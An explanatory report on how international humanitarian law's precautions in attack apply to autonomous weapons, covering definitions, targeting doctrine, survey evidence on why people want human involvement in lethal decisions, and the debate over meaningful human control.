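# Human control over military targeting: precautions in attack and the duty to cancel when weapons are autonomous

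## Autonomous weapons, the targeting process and the duties of an attacker

International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, is the body of treaties and custom that limits how the parties to a war may fight. Some of its rules require an attacker to find out what the target is, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and stop if the attack turns out to be unlawful. These duties, known as precautions in attack, are easiest to apply when somebody knows which object the weapon is going to hit. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know this, because the user supplies only a description of the kind of thing to strike, and the weapon's sensors and software find an object that fits after the weapon is activated. Governments, armed forces and lawyers disagree about who then takes the precautions, and when.

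### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by its user, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed, sound or radar emissions, and the system applies force when the readings match a stored description called the target profile. The matching may use artificial intelligence or much simpler technology. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, point out that the people who use such a weapon will not necessarily know exactly what it will strike, where or when, because its surroundings trigger the strike.

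Autonomous weapons have existed for decades. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles. According to the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it entered service with the US Navy in 1980 and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. During an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, without input from an operator. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles while it searches for a target. It flies into an area that its user has set, detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without anyone confirming the choice.

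Whether mines count as autonomous weapons depends on how strictly one reads the word "select". The ICRC counts mines that go off when a person or vehicle comes near as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari thinks they are not, because a mine typically reacts to a stimulus and doesn't choose between possible targets.

Three other kinds of system are often confused with autonomous weapons. One is the remotely piloted drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, whose crew on the ground watches the video, picks the target and releases the missile. The crew may be thousands of kilometres away, but that does not make the drone autonomous. Nor does an autopilot, because the ICRC does not class a system as an autonomous weapon if only functions like navigation are autonomous.

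A fire-and-forget missile needs no guidance after launch, but a person has already chosen its target. Some cruise missiles fly to fixed coordinates. An anti-radiation missile fired at a particular air-defence radar homes in on that radar's emissions, which improves its aim without giving it a choice of target. US policy classifies such weapons as semi-autonomous, but the same hardware can fall on either side of that definition depending on how it is used. Sari notes that if the operator widens the search so that the missile may strike any radar of a certain type within an area, it begins to fall into the same group as the Harpy.

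A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks targets for people to decide on but does not itself apply force. The US military's Project Maven detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite imagery. Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data to suggest targets to analysts. With such software, a person makes at least one decision before any force is used, though in practice that decision is sometimes only a click to confirm.

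The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons any new rules would cover. Britain's defence ministry once used the word "autonomous" only for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and on that basis said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cite this as a definition shaped to serve a political purpose. They also find the usual definition too broad because it includes anti-radiation missiles and landmines as well as armed drones.

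Governments have argued over the wording for more than a decade in a Geneva group of experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. The group adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026 (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by consensus according to a UN transcript. Its characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which Lundgren and Wood reproduce, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target with deadly effect without the operator intervening. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft characterisation workable and urged states not to narrow it.

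The boundary that goes with the definition is more useful to a commander than the definition itself. A system falls outside the definition if the personnel running the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. In another UN transcript, the group's chair explains that personnel who have identified a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets, but that the weapon is autonomous if personnel have only named a category and the system determines which objects within it to strike. None of this is treaty law yet. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the convention's November 2026 review conference as opening a path towards an agreement, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia kept the conference from giving a mandate to negotiate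 a treaty.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often sort weapons by the human's role in the "loop" from sensing to firing. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each strike. With a human on the loop, it strikes by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. A weapon can be autonomous and still have a human on the loop; the US definition expressly includes weapons that their operators can override.

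The labels are a poor guide to the quality of control. They describe a person's place in the process but not how long that person has to decide, what the screen shows, or whether anyone could realistically refuse. An operator who approves each proposed target after a glance at a grainy image is in the loop, and so is one who spends an hour comparing independent sources. If a weapon fires faster than a human can react, an operator on the loop has no chance to use the stop button. A weapon with nobody on the loop may still be under fairly tight control if its user has confined it to an empty patch of sea for ten minutes.

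The labels can also mislead about the law. Sari reports that some delegations in Geneva worried a weapon could fall outside the definition if a person merely rubber-stamped the machine's proposals. Boulanin and colleagues found no general answer in existing law to the separate, disputed question of how much control is enough.

### How armed forces choose targets, and where activation falls

Armed forces usually select targets in stages. NATO doctrine, which Sari goes through in detail, describes a cycle in which staff start with a large pool of possible targets and keep narrowing it.

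Planned targeting, which the doctrine calls "deliberate", deals with targets that staff already know exist. First, NATO's governing council gives political approval to the sets of targets that may enter the process, and the commander issues guidance. Analysts then locate and describe candidates and gather evidence on each, and a quality review checks whether the evidence is accurate and current. A validation review determines whether each candidate is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would fit the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. Staff rank the validated targets, match weapons to them and assess the likely civilian harm, and the commander approves a final prioritised list. Before firing, the unit must still achieve positive identification, which means confirming that what it is about to attack is the validated target.

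Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan or that nobody foresaw, such as a launcher that drives out of a barn, fires and drives off again. The staff ask much the same questions as for planned targets, but more quickly, through a sequence that the doctrine lists as find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. At the "target" step, a commander approves the engagement of the specific object that the force has found.

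The use of an autonomous weapon combines parts of planned and dynamic targeting. Before activation, people do much of the planned work when they choose a category of target, approve a target profile, and decide where and for how long the weapon may search. But they have not validated any individual object, because nobody has found one yet. Finding, fixing and the decision to engage all take place inside the weapon after activation. Sari observes that this resembles the dynamic sequence far more than the planned one. A successful match with the profile serves as both positive identification and the commander's approval.

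Sari argues that a weapon that ran the whole targeting cycle by itself, from discovery to validation, is not a realistic prospect for now, because it would need something close to an intelligence headquarters on board. The most often cited case is the reported use of Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munitions in Libya in 2020. A UN panel said these munitions had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari answers that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the munitions developed and validated their own targets.

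Lawyers also disagree about when the attack begins. The ICRC says it begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last point at which a human can make the legal assessments. Sari argues that one of those assessments, verifying the target, cannot be complete by then.

### What an attacker may hit

An attacker may lawfully target combatants, civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. It may not target wounded or surrendering fighters. An object is civilian unless it meets both conditions for a military objective: it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

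Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military objectives by nature. A hotel becomes one by use while troops sleep in it, as does a civilian lorry while it carries soldiers to the front. Once the soldiers get out, the lorry is most likely a civilian object again. A hill that matters to the battle qualifies by location, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross qualifies by purpose, which means intended future use.

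The difference between objects that are military by nature and those that are military by use matters in practice for autonomous weapons. A tank will very probably still be a military objective an hour after the weapon is activated, but a requisitioned lorry may not be, even though its outline will be the same. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger. It therefore wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Present practice mostly fits this limit already, with weapons that fire at missiles, radars and ships in places where civilians are absent.

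*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article more favourable to these weapons, argues that in wars between regular armies, distinguishing targets is often a fairly simple matter of recognising objects. It concedes that an anti-tank weapon might mistake civilian construction machinery for armour, but argues that this would count against particular uses of the weapon, not the weapon itself. That is a fair point, but the commander still needs to know what else in the area looks like a tank. A valid target category also does not guarantee that the weapon will identify objects correctly. Rocket launchers as a class are military objectives by nature, Sari writes, but that does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry.

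### Article 57 as a checklist

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions an attacker must take. The ICRC pairs each precaution with a rule of customary law, which is unwritten law based on what states do and accept as binding.

| Duty | Article 57 | Customary rule | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant care | (1) | 15 | Take constant care in military operations to spare civilians and civilian objects |
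| Verification | (2)(a)(i) | 16 | Do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a military objective and that no rule protects it |
| Choice of means | (2)(a)(ii) | 17 | Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm |
| Proportionality | (2)(a)(iii) | 18 | Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated |
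| Cancellation or suspension | (2)(b) | 19 | Call off or pause an attack once it is apparent that the target is no military objective or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive |
| Warning | (2)(c) | 20 | Give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit |
| Choice between targets | (3) | 21 | Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least |

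The duties depend on one another. Proportionality requires an attacker to weigh civilian harm against the advantage of hitting a military objective, so the attacker must first establish that the target is a military objective. The duty to cancel relies on information continuing to arrive after the order is given, and the ICRC infers from this duty that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own.

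The list also does not forbid all harm to civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that an attacker may go ahead knowing that civilians will die, provided that the target is military, the attacker has kept the harm as low as possible, and the harm is proportionate to the military gain.

Several of these duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria took this to mean only the higher levels of command. That reading has lost support. The British military manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, and the test is whether a person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack. An officer who chooses the search area and running time of an autonomous weapon would seem to meet that test easily.

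The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States and Israel have not. Many of its rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty. An American commander therefore has a duty to verify targets under customary law, while a British commander has that duty under both customary law and the Protocol. The law of armed conflict also binds armed groups that are parties to a conflict.

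### What "feasible" means

Much of the checklist depends on what is "feasible". Feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Sari lists some of the military considerations, including the danger to an attacker's own troops in gathering more information, competing demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft, and which weapons are available. An army with drones overhead all day can feasibly do more than a platoon with binoculars, so the law requires more of it.

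The duty to verify targets is judged by the attacker's effort rather than the outcome. The ICRC's drafts for the Protocol included a version that would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives. Britain objected that this absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the conference settled on feasibility. An attacker who checks properly but is still wrong has therefore not broken the duty, while one who skips a practicable check has broken it even if the target turns out to be a military objective. Courts assess the decision from the perspective of the person who made it, based on the information reasonably available at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a judgment in the trials that followed the Second World War.

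Article 57 governs the attacker's choice of weapon, including the choice to use an autonomous system. The ICRC rejects the argument that a precaution was not feasible because the weapon did not allow it. If another available weapon would let a human intervene before the strike, or would leave time for a warning, the attacker may have to use that weapon instead.

### An example: the search for rocket launchers

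Suppose that enemy forces are firing rockets from mobile launchers somewhere behind the front. A commander considers sending an autonomous system that carries several munitions to look for them. The case is invented, its figures describe no real weapon, and all of them are assumptions:

- The system searches an area of 100 square kilometres for one hour.
- In that time it encounters 2 rocket launchers and 200 civilian lorries.
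- Its software matches 95% of launchers to the target profile.
- It also matches 1% of civilian lorries to the same profile.
- It strikes every match unless somebody stops it.

The launchers are military objectives by nature. The lorries are civilian objects, and none is carrying troops or ammunition. The two percentages hold for this area, hour and weather. They could be quite different in fog or among vehicles of a different shape. The commander knows that launchers are somewhere in the area but not which ones or where, and has given the system a category of target instead of a particular formation. The system is therefore an autonomous weapon under the distinction the chair drew in Geneva.

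## Why survey respondents want a human involved in targeting

The commander in the rocket-launcher example could let the system strike whenever it finds a match, or require a person to approve each strike first. Most survey respondents would prefer human approval. Their reasons matter because a more accurate weapon might satisfy someone who fears mistakes, but not someone who thinks only humans should decide to kill. The surveys show the preference much more clearly than the reasons for it.

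### Where support drops

In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), 1,000 in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five European Union countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involve lethal force and three do not. Within each set, the software takes over more of the decision with each use. The averages below are simple means of the nine national results.

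| What the AI does | Lethal force | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | No | 5.27 | 5.04 (Finland) | 5.50 (China) |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | No | 5.15 | 4.94 (UK) | 5.47 (China) |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 5.10 | 4.71 (UK) | 5.52 (China) |
| Identifies potential targets for future air strikes | Yes | 5.05 | 4.67 (UK) | 5.41 (China) |
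| Suggests attack options during combat | Yes | 4.92 | 4.45 (UK) | 5.40 (China) |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 4.51 | 3.89 (UK) | 5.06 (Taiwan) |

Support is similar for the first five uses. It then drops by about 0.4 points for the sixth, the only one that describes an autonomous weapon, which ranked last in all nine countries. Its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain, so the overall response looks more like unease than rejection.

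The sixth item was also worded fairly mildly, since it describes a "defence system" that destroys enemy units and does not mention civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an item about an offensive weapon would have shown a stronger link with moral opposition. The drop from the fifth item to the sixth does not isolate the effect of removing the human, because the fifth system only gives advice while the sixth kills. Many Europeans also gave no rating for the sixth item, including 326 of the 1,000 respondents in France, compared with 97 in China.

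The same respondents agreed strongly that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The average was 6.05 in the United States and 5.71 in Taiwan, where respondents nonetheless gave the autonomous defence system 5.06. Some of this agreement probably comes from a habit of agreeing with any statement in a questionnaire, so high agreement with a principle is weaker evidence than it looks. The Taiwanese sample also agreed, on average, that military force is never justified (5.48) and that Taiwan should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31).

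Jungherr and colleagues tested three explanations for the ratings. People might judge military AI as they judge AI in general, by a moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions, or as another instrument of military power. Across all six uses combined, the belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support. Each additional point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, with the other attitudes in the model held constant. Hawkishness, or readiness to accept military force, came second at 0.17, and the moral objection had almost no association with support (−0.01).

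In a separate analysis of the sixth use, which the researchers had not planned in advance, people with a stronger moral objection gave that use lower ratings. The standardised coefficient, which puts all the attitudes on a common scale, was −0.17, compared with −0.02 for the six uses together. Belief in AI's benefits was still the stronger predictor, at 0.74.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw more risks in AI supported its military use slightly more (0.10). Perhaps these people think their country cannot leave a dangerous technology to its rivals, or perhaps they regard AI as important, for good and ill. The researchers say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data, and a habit of agreeing with every survey statement could also account for part of the result.

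### What the polls add

American polls from early 2026 used blunter questions and got more lopsided answers. The two polls below were conducted around the time of a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted on 25 February, 79% of the 1,976 adults surveyed said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The share was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Less than two weeks later, 73% of the 2,200 adults in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by an advocacy group, supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force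 before an AI-powered system can take a life.

Responses depend on the exact wording of the question. When ARI also asked whether AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57% disagreed, well below the 73% who wanted to require human approval. Some people evidently want human approval as the general policy without ruling out every exception. ARI also found that 75% agreed such decisions should not be left "entirely" to AI, but that statement is so mild that we can learn little from the result.

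Many people who oppose deploying these weapons still support research into them. In Morning Consult's poll, 21% of respondents wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% favoured research without deployment, and 13% opposed even the research. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed the development of AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion shifted towards development when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on them.

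Older polls found majorities against autonomous weapons too. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found about 55% of Americans opposed in 2013. *Six in Ten* (Ipsos, 2019) reported that 61% of 18,795 people in 26 countries opposed the use of such weapons in war and 22% supported it. Indians supported it by 50% to 37%, and Israelis were evenly divided. The milder ratings of 2026 don't establish that the public has become more accepting, because Ipsos asked about "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in war, while the 2026 ratings were of a defence system that destroys enemy units.

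### Four reasons and how to tell them apart

People might want a human involved because they fear errors, want someone to be held responsible for the harm, think a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity, or distrust AI in general. A simple poll question cannot show which reason a respondent has, since all four lead to the same answer.

Varying the rocket-launcher example can help separate the reasons for wanting a human involved. Suppose the commander could instead send a remotely piloted drone whose operators would mistake lorries for launchers exactly as often as the software does. Someone who wants a human involved only because they fear errors would have no reason to prefer the operators. Someone worried about who answers for a lorry hit by mistake should be less worried once a named officer takes responsibility. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity would still object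 if the system never hit a lorry, because it would still kill the launchers' crews. And someone who objects to AI as such should already object when the software only suggests targets to an analyst.

In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran an experiment with 999 Americans, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023). Participants read about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could attack with either a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot picks the target, or an autonomous one. Participants said which drone the commander should use. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents and about the officers who would be accountable.

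#### Fear of error

Only 7% of participants who were told nothing about the risk of misidentifying civilians chose the autonomous drone. When participants learned that the two drones were equally risky, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled, which implies that roughly 13% chose it. When they learned that the remote-controlled drone was modestly riskier, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies roughly 60%. A bigger safety advantage for the autonomous drone made no significant further difference.

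Unless told otherwise, people assume that an autonomous drone is more likely to misidentify its target. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, participants put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Many of those who explained their choice in the main experiment also wrote that a person would be better at telling civilians from fighters.

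For *Mind over Metal*, the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk moved opinion in a similar way in all four countries, though respondents in China were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. The experiment also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, because earlier scenarios had often featured terrorists, and people might accept weapons against terrorists that they would reject against an ordinary army. The type of enemy made no significant difference.

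Fear of error does not fully explain the preference for a human pilot. If it did, people who thought the two drones equally risky should have split about evenly between them. Most still chose the human pilot when researchers gave them figures showing equal risk. They may not have believed those figures, but in the survey of 300, people who had themselves estimated the risks as roughly equal also leaned towards the remote-controlled drone.

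#### Someone to answer for the harm

Concern about accountability does not seem to explain why respondents want a human involved. One group in *Algorithmic Aversion?* learned that officers in the chain of command were responsible for minimising the risk and would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. They were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read the same risk figures without this assurance.

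In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold somebody legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to hold somebody morally responsible. But people with these concerns were neither more nor less likely than others to favour the autonomous drone. The experiment may have underestimated the concern, since a sentence saying that officers would be held accountable will not reassure anybody who doubts that armies punish their own. A better test would describe an actual investigation, with a named officer and a penalty.

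#### Dignity

Dignity is harder to test, because a researcher can change a drone's error rate or add an accountable officer, but cannot remove the machine's decision to kill and still have an autonomous drone. *Algorithmic Aversion?* therefore relied on a correlation. A month after the experiment, 836 of the participants answered questions about dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those who scored higher on concern for dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But the association depended on the risk to civilians, and many people set the concern aside when the autonomous drone was even modestly safer.

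The word "dignity" may not capture what bothers people. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between death by an autonomous drone and death by a remote-controlled one, although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. One participant in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Greater accuracy would not remove this moral objection, which is more about who kills than about how the victim is treated. Lawyers who use dignity to argue for a legal rule mean something more specific.

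An experiment on other weapons makes a moral objection of this kind more plausible. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, showed 1,046 American adults descriptions of military strikes and randomly varied the weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the chance of success. Casualties had the strongest effect, but the type of weapon also mattered. Respondents found cyber attacks most acceptable, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon even when it was less effective or would kill more people. The experiment didn't include autonomous weapons, so it doesn't prove a taboo against them, but it does show that people can reject a type of weapon for reasons other than expected casualties.

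#### Distrust of AI in general

General attitudes to AI explain a lot about who supports military AI but much less about which uses people object to. In the nine-country study, people who think AI benefits society rated all its military uses higher. But all six items in that study involved AI. If people simply distrusted AI, they should have given the analysis of satellite images a low rating too, but it averaged 5.27. General distrust therefore doesn't explain the extra drop at the sixth item, which is at least partly due to the moral objection.

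When pollsters directly asked opponents of autonomous weapons for their reasons in a 2020 Ipsos survey cited in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 66% said that the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable, and 42% that they might malfunction. In the experiment, however, information about error had by far the largest effect. These results are compatible, because people can easily endorse several reasons on a list, and the one they endorse most readily need not decide their choice when civilians' lives are at stake. But the experiment also favours error, because it is the only one of these concerns that a researcher can introduce or remove by changing a number.

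There is strong evidence that people fear mistakes, and decent evidence that some of them also have a moral objection that accuracy would not remove. The claim that accountability drives the preference for human involvement is, so far, mostly an assumption.

### Human control on a limited budget

People asked whether they want human control can say yes without giving up anything else. Researchers in Australia made people choose between human control and other features. Between March and May 2023, they asked 1,980 people to improve two autonomous systems with a budget that covered at most about a quarter of the available options. Before they started, 54% of the participants said they supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets, and 33% said they did not.

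The first system was a mine-clearing submarine that, by default, detonates a mine by itself if it is 99% sure it has found one. Participants could spend money on human control, better sensors, extra batteries or more Australian-made parts, and they increased human control least often. Of the participants, 31% left the submarine fully autonomous, and 61% chose the smallest increase in human control, which has the submarine ask permission when it is less than 99% sure. Only 7% wanted a human to approve every detonation.

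Participants learned that the second system, a drone that drops bombs, had hit the intended target in 98% of cases. For this drone, 28% paid for human-assisted decision-making. Larger shares bought video recordings of the bombings (40%), an emergency communication system (39%) and spare battery power (32%).

Respondents' written reasons show that several of these purchases served the same purpose as human control. People wanted video to check whether the drone had hit the right target, settle disputes, record possible war crimes or improve the system. They bought batteries and sensors so that the machine would work reliably and return, rather than get lost or fall into an adversary's hands. Many treated human control as a safeguard when the stakes were high. They found a mistake deep under water tolerable but wanted somebody to check when bombs were used over places where people live.

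Participants' stated opinions only loosely matched what they bought for the drone. The researchers grouped participants by the features they chose. In the largest group, 58% of the sample, nobody bought human-assisted decision-making, although only 59% had said they supported autonomous systems. In the group where almost everybody bought it, 45% had said they supported autonomous systems.

These percentages depend on what respondents had to give up for human control, so they don't measure how many Australians care about it. More would presumably have chosen it if they had to give up less. The 98% figure may also have eased the fear that makes people want a human involved. But the submarine result suggests a compromise that yes-or-no polls cannot detect, in which the machine handles the clear cases and refers the doubtful ones to a person. In the rocket-launcher search, a person would check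 the uncertain matches and leave the rest to the software. Whether that is enough depends on how reliably the software identifies matches that could be wrong.

### Soldiers and officers

The little evidence there is suggests that soldiers do not welcome autonomous weapons, even though these could keep them out of danger. Carpenter reported in Good Authority, after the first Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, that serving personnel and veterans in her survey of 1,000 Americans opposed them even more than civilians did. Supporters typically said the weapons would protect "our troops", but active-duty respondents did not share this reasoning and were less favourable than their own families.

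The size of that gap is uncertain because a survey of 1,000 people from the general population cannot have included many serving soldiers. The survey is also more than a decade old and does not separate officers, who would have to choose the search area and answer for the strike, from the soldiers under their command.

Newer figures cover military families, but only on the related question of whether a company may limit what the armed forces do with its software. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters in March. Among those from military families, 44% sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon and 35% with the defence secretary. Among all voters, the split was 47% to 31%, so military families were slightly friendlier to the Pentagon. A voter could want human approval of every strike and still think that Congress,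 rather than a company, should decide this.

### From public opinion to law

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons use surveys to make a legal argument as well as a political one. They invoke the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899 and has a later version in Additional Protocol I. Under the clause, when treaties do not cover a case, people in war are still protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience". Campaigners argue that if most people find it abhorrent to let machines decide whom to kill, then public conscience already forbids it, or at least obliges governments to ban it by treaty.

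The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself. Lawyers dispute this, because the clause can also be read as a reminder that custom applies where treaties are silent. The second is that surveys can measure public conscience. The third is that the surveys have measured an objection to the weapons themselves, not only to some ways of using them.

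Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons had argued in Geneva that public opinion was too fickle, too divided and too easily manipulated to serve as a legal standard, and that it might rest on self-interest or on fears stirred up by hype. Writing in Good Authority, Carpenter took no side on how much the Martens Clause should count, but argued that if states invoke the public conscience, researchers can and should measure it, and can check whether it rests on humanitarian principles by asking people for their reasons. She therefore asked her survey respondents to explain their views in their own words. Supporters of the weapons talked mostly about national interest and American lives. Opponents of the weapons talked about humanity, moral conscience and foreign civilians, and very few of them mentioned a robot uprising.

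Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, doubted that such answers reveal so much. In his own experiments, opposition weakened substantially when autonomous weapons were more useful militarily than the alternatives. Carpenter thought his study "biased in favor of killer robots", which he denied in Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). He argued there that a bare question about autonomous weapons mixes up people's views of autonomy with their views of weapons, since somebody who opposes all weapons will oppose these too. Open-ended questions are also a problem, because many people have no settled view and give unstable answers, and moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to put into words. Horowitz wanted to use several methods side by side.

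*How to Engage the Public* (2015) makes the opposite complaint, that some polls bias the answers by asking only about specific applications and not about the general features of the technology. Any wording has one of these problems, because a question measures a vague impression if it gives no context and a reaction to a particular scenario if it does.

Horowitz is right about survey questions asked without context. Later experiments confirm that people who reject autonomous weapons in general will often accept one in a particular case. But someone who switches to the autonomous drone on learning that it would kill fewer civilians is still acting on a moral principle, so opponents of a ban were wrong to call this opposition fickle. Concern for civilians is a very clear example of the "principles of humanity". The switch does weaken the use of the Martens Clause to support a permanent ban,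 because many people would drop their objection if the weapons became reliably better than human crews.

The shift in the Gallup poll is more awkward for campaigners, because respondents changed their minds over the prospect of a rival getting the weapons first, a reason unrelated to civilians. It is also unclear whose conscience counts. A clause meant for all nations can hardly rest on polls of Americans, and in the Ipsos survey more respondents in India, the most populous country, supported the weapons than opposed them. Much of the public is also still undecided. In February 2026, with the dispute in the news, 56% of Morning Consult's respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

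The surveys support requiring human involvement more firmly than banning the technology, since large majorities of Americans in both parties want a human to make the final decision. But even that answer is hard to turn into a rule. Read literally, "any use of lethal force" would include a Harpy's attack on a radar and its crew. The question did not mention weapons that armed forces already have, so it is unclear how many of the 79% would want to give them up.

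## What meaningful human control requires as a legal standard

Campaigners and many governments call the rule they want "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, when it called for a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under such control. The phrase spread quickly, partly because people could use it without committing to very much.

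### Two premises and an undefined adjective

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper that Heather Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36 for the Geneva talks, traces the demand for such control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer told them to, without understanding the situation, does not really have control.

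The second premise is meant to stop governments from complying only formally, by seating a person in front of a screen. But the two premises exclude only the extremes, leaving open how far away the person may be, in distance or time, and how much that person has to understand. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that they use "meaningful" mainly to signal that the concept still needs a definition, and they expect the decision about where to draw the line to be political as well as technical.

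Proposals for meaningful human control suggest four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, qualities that engineers have since tried to turn into design requirements. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate. A person has to act in time, with some possibility of intervening later. People, including the organisations behind the weapon, must be accountable for what happens.

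The requirement to act in time means that a user must start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. In the rocket-launcher example, a commander who relies on yesterday's count of lorries may fail this test even if the count was accurate when it was made.

The paper is less clear about intervention. It allows "another system, process, or human" to intervene, which suggests that an automatic cut-out could be enough, but it later treats a person's ability to act and intervene as key. A weapon that shuts itself down when its sensors fail would meet the standard on the first reading but not necessarily on the second.

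The phrase "individual attacks" leaves a bigger gap. The ICRC's view that an attack begins at activation suggests that the whole one-hour search is a single attack, in which case one decision by the commander can cover every strike in that hour. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander has to control each of them, and the system as described could not lawfully operate under such a rule. Two governments could therefore agree to the same wording on meaningful human control and still disagree about almost every autonomous weapon.

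### The rival wordings

The United States prefers to speak of human judgment rather than control. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva group, the United States explained that "appropriate" is flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. It also said that judgment over the use of force does not require hands-on control of the weapon. A commander who decides why, when and where to use a weapon may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then finds its own targets.

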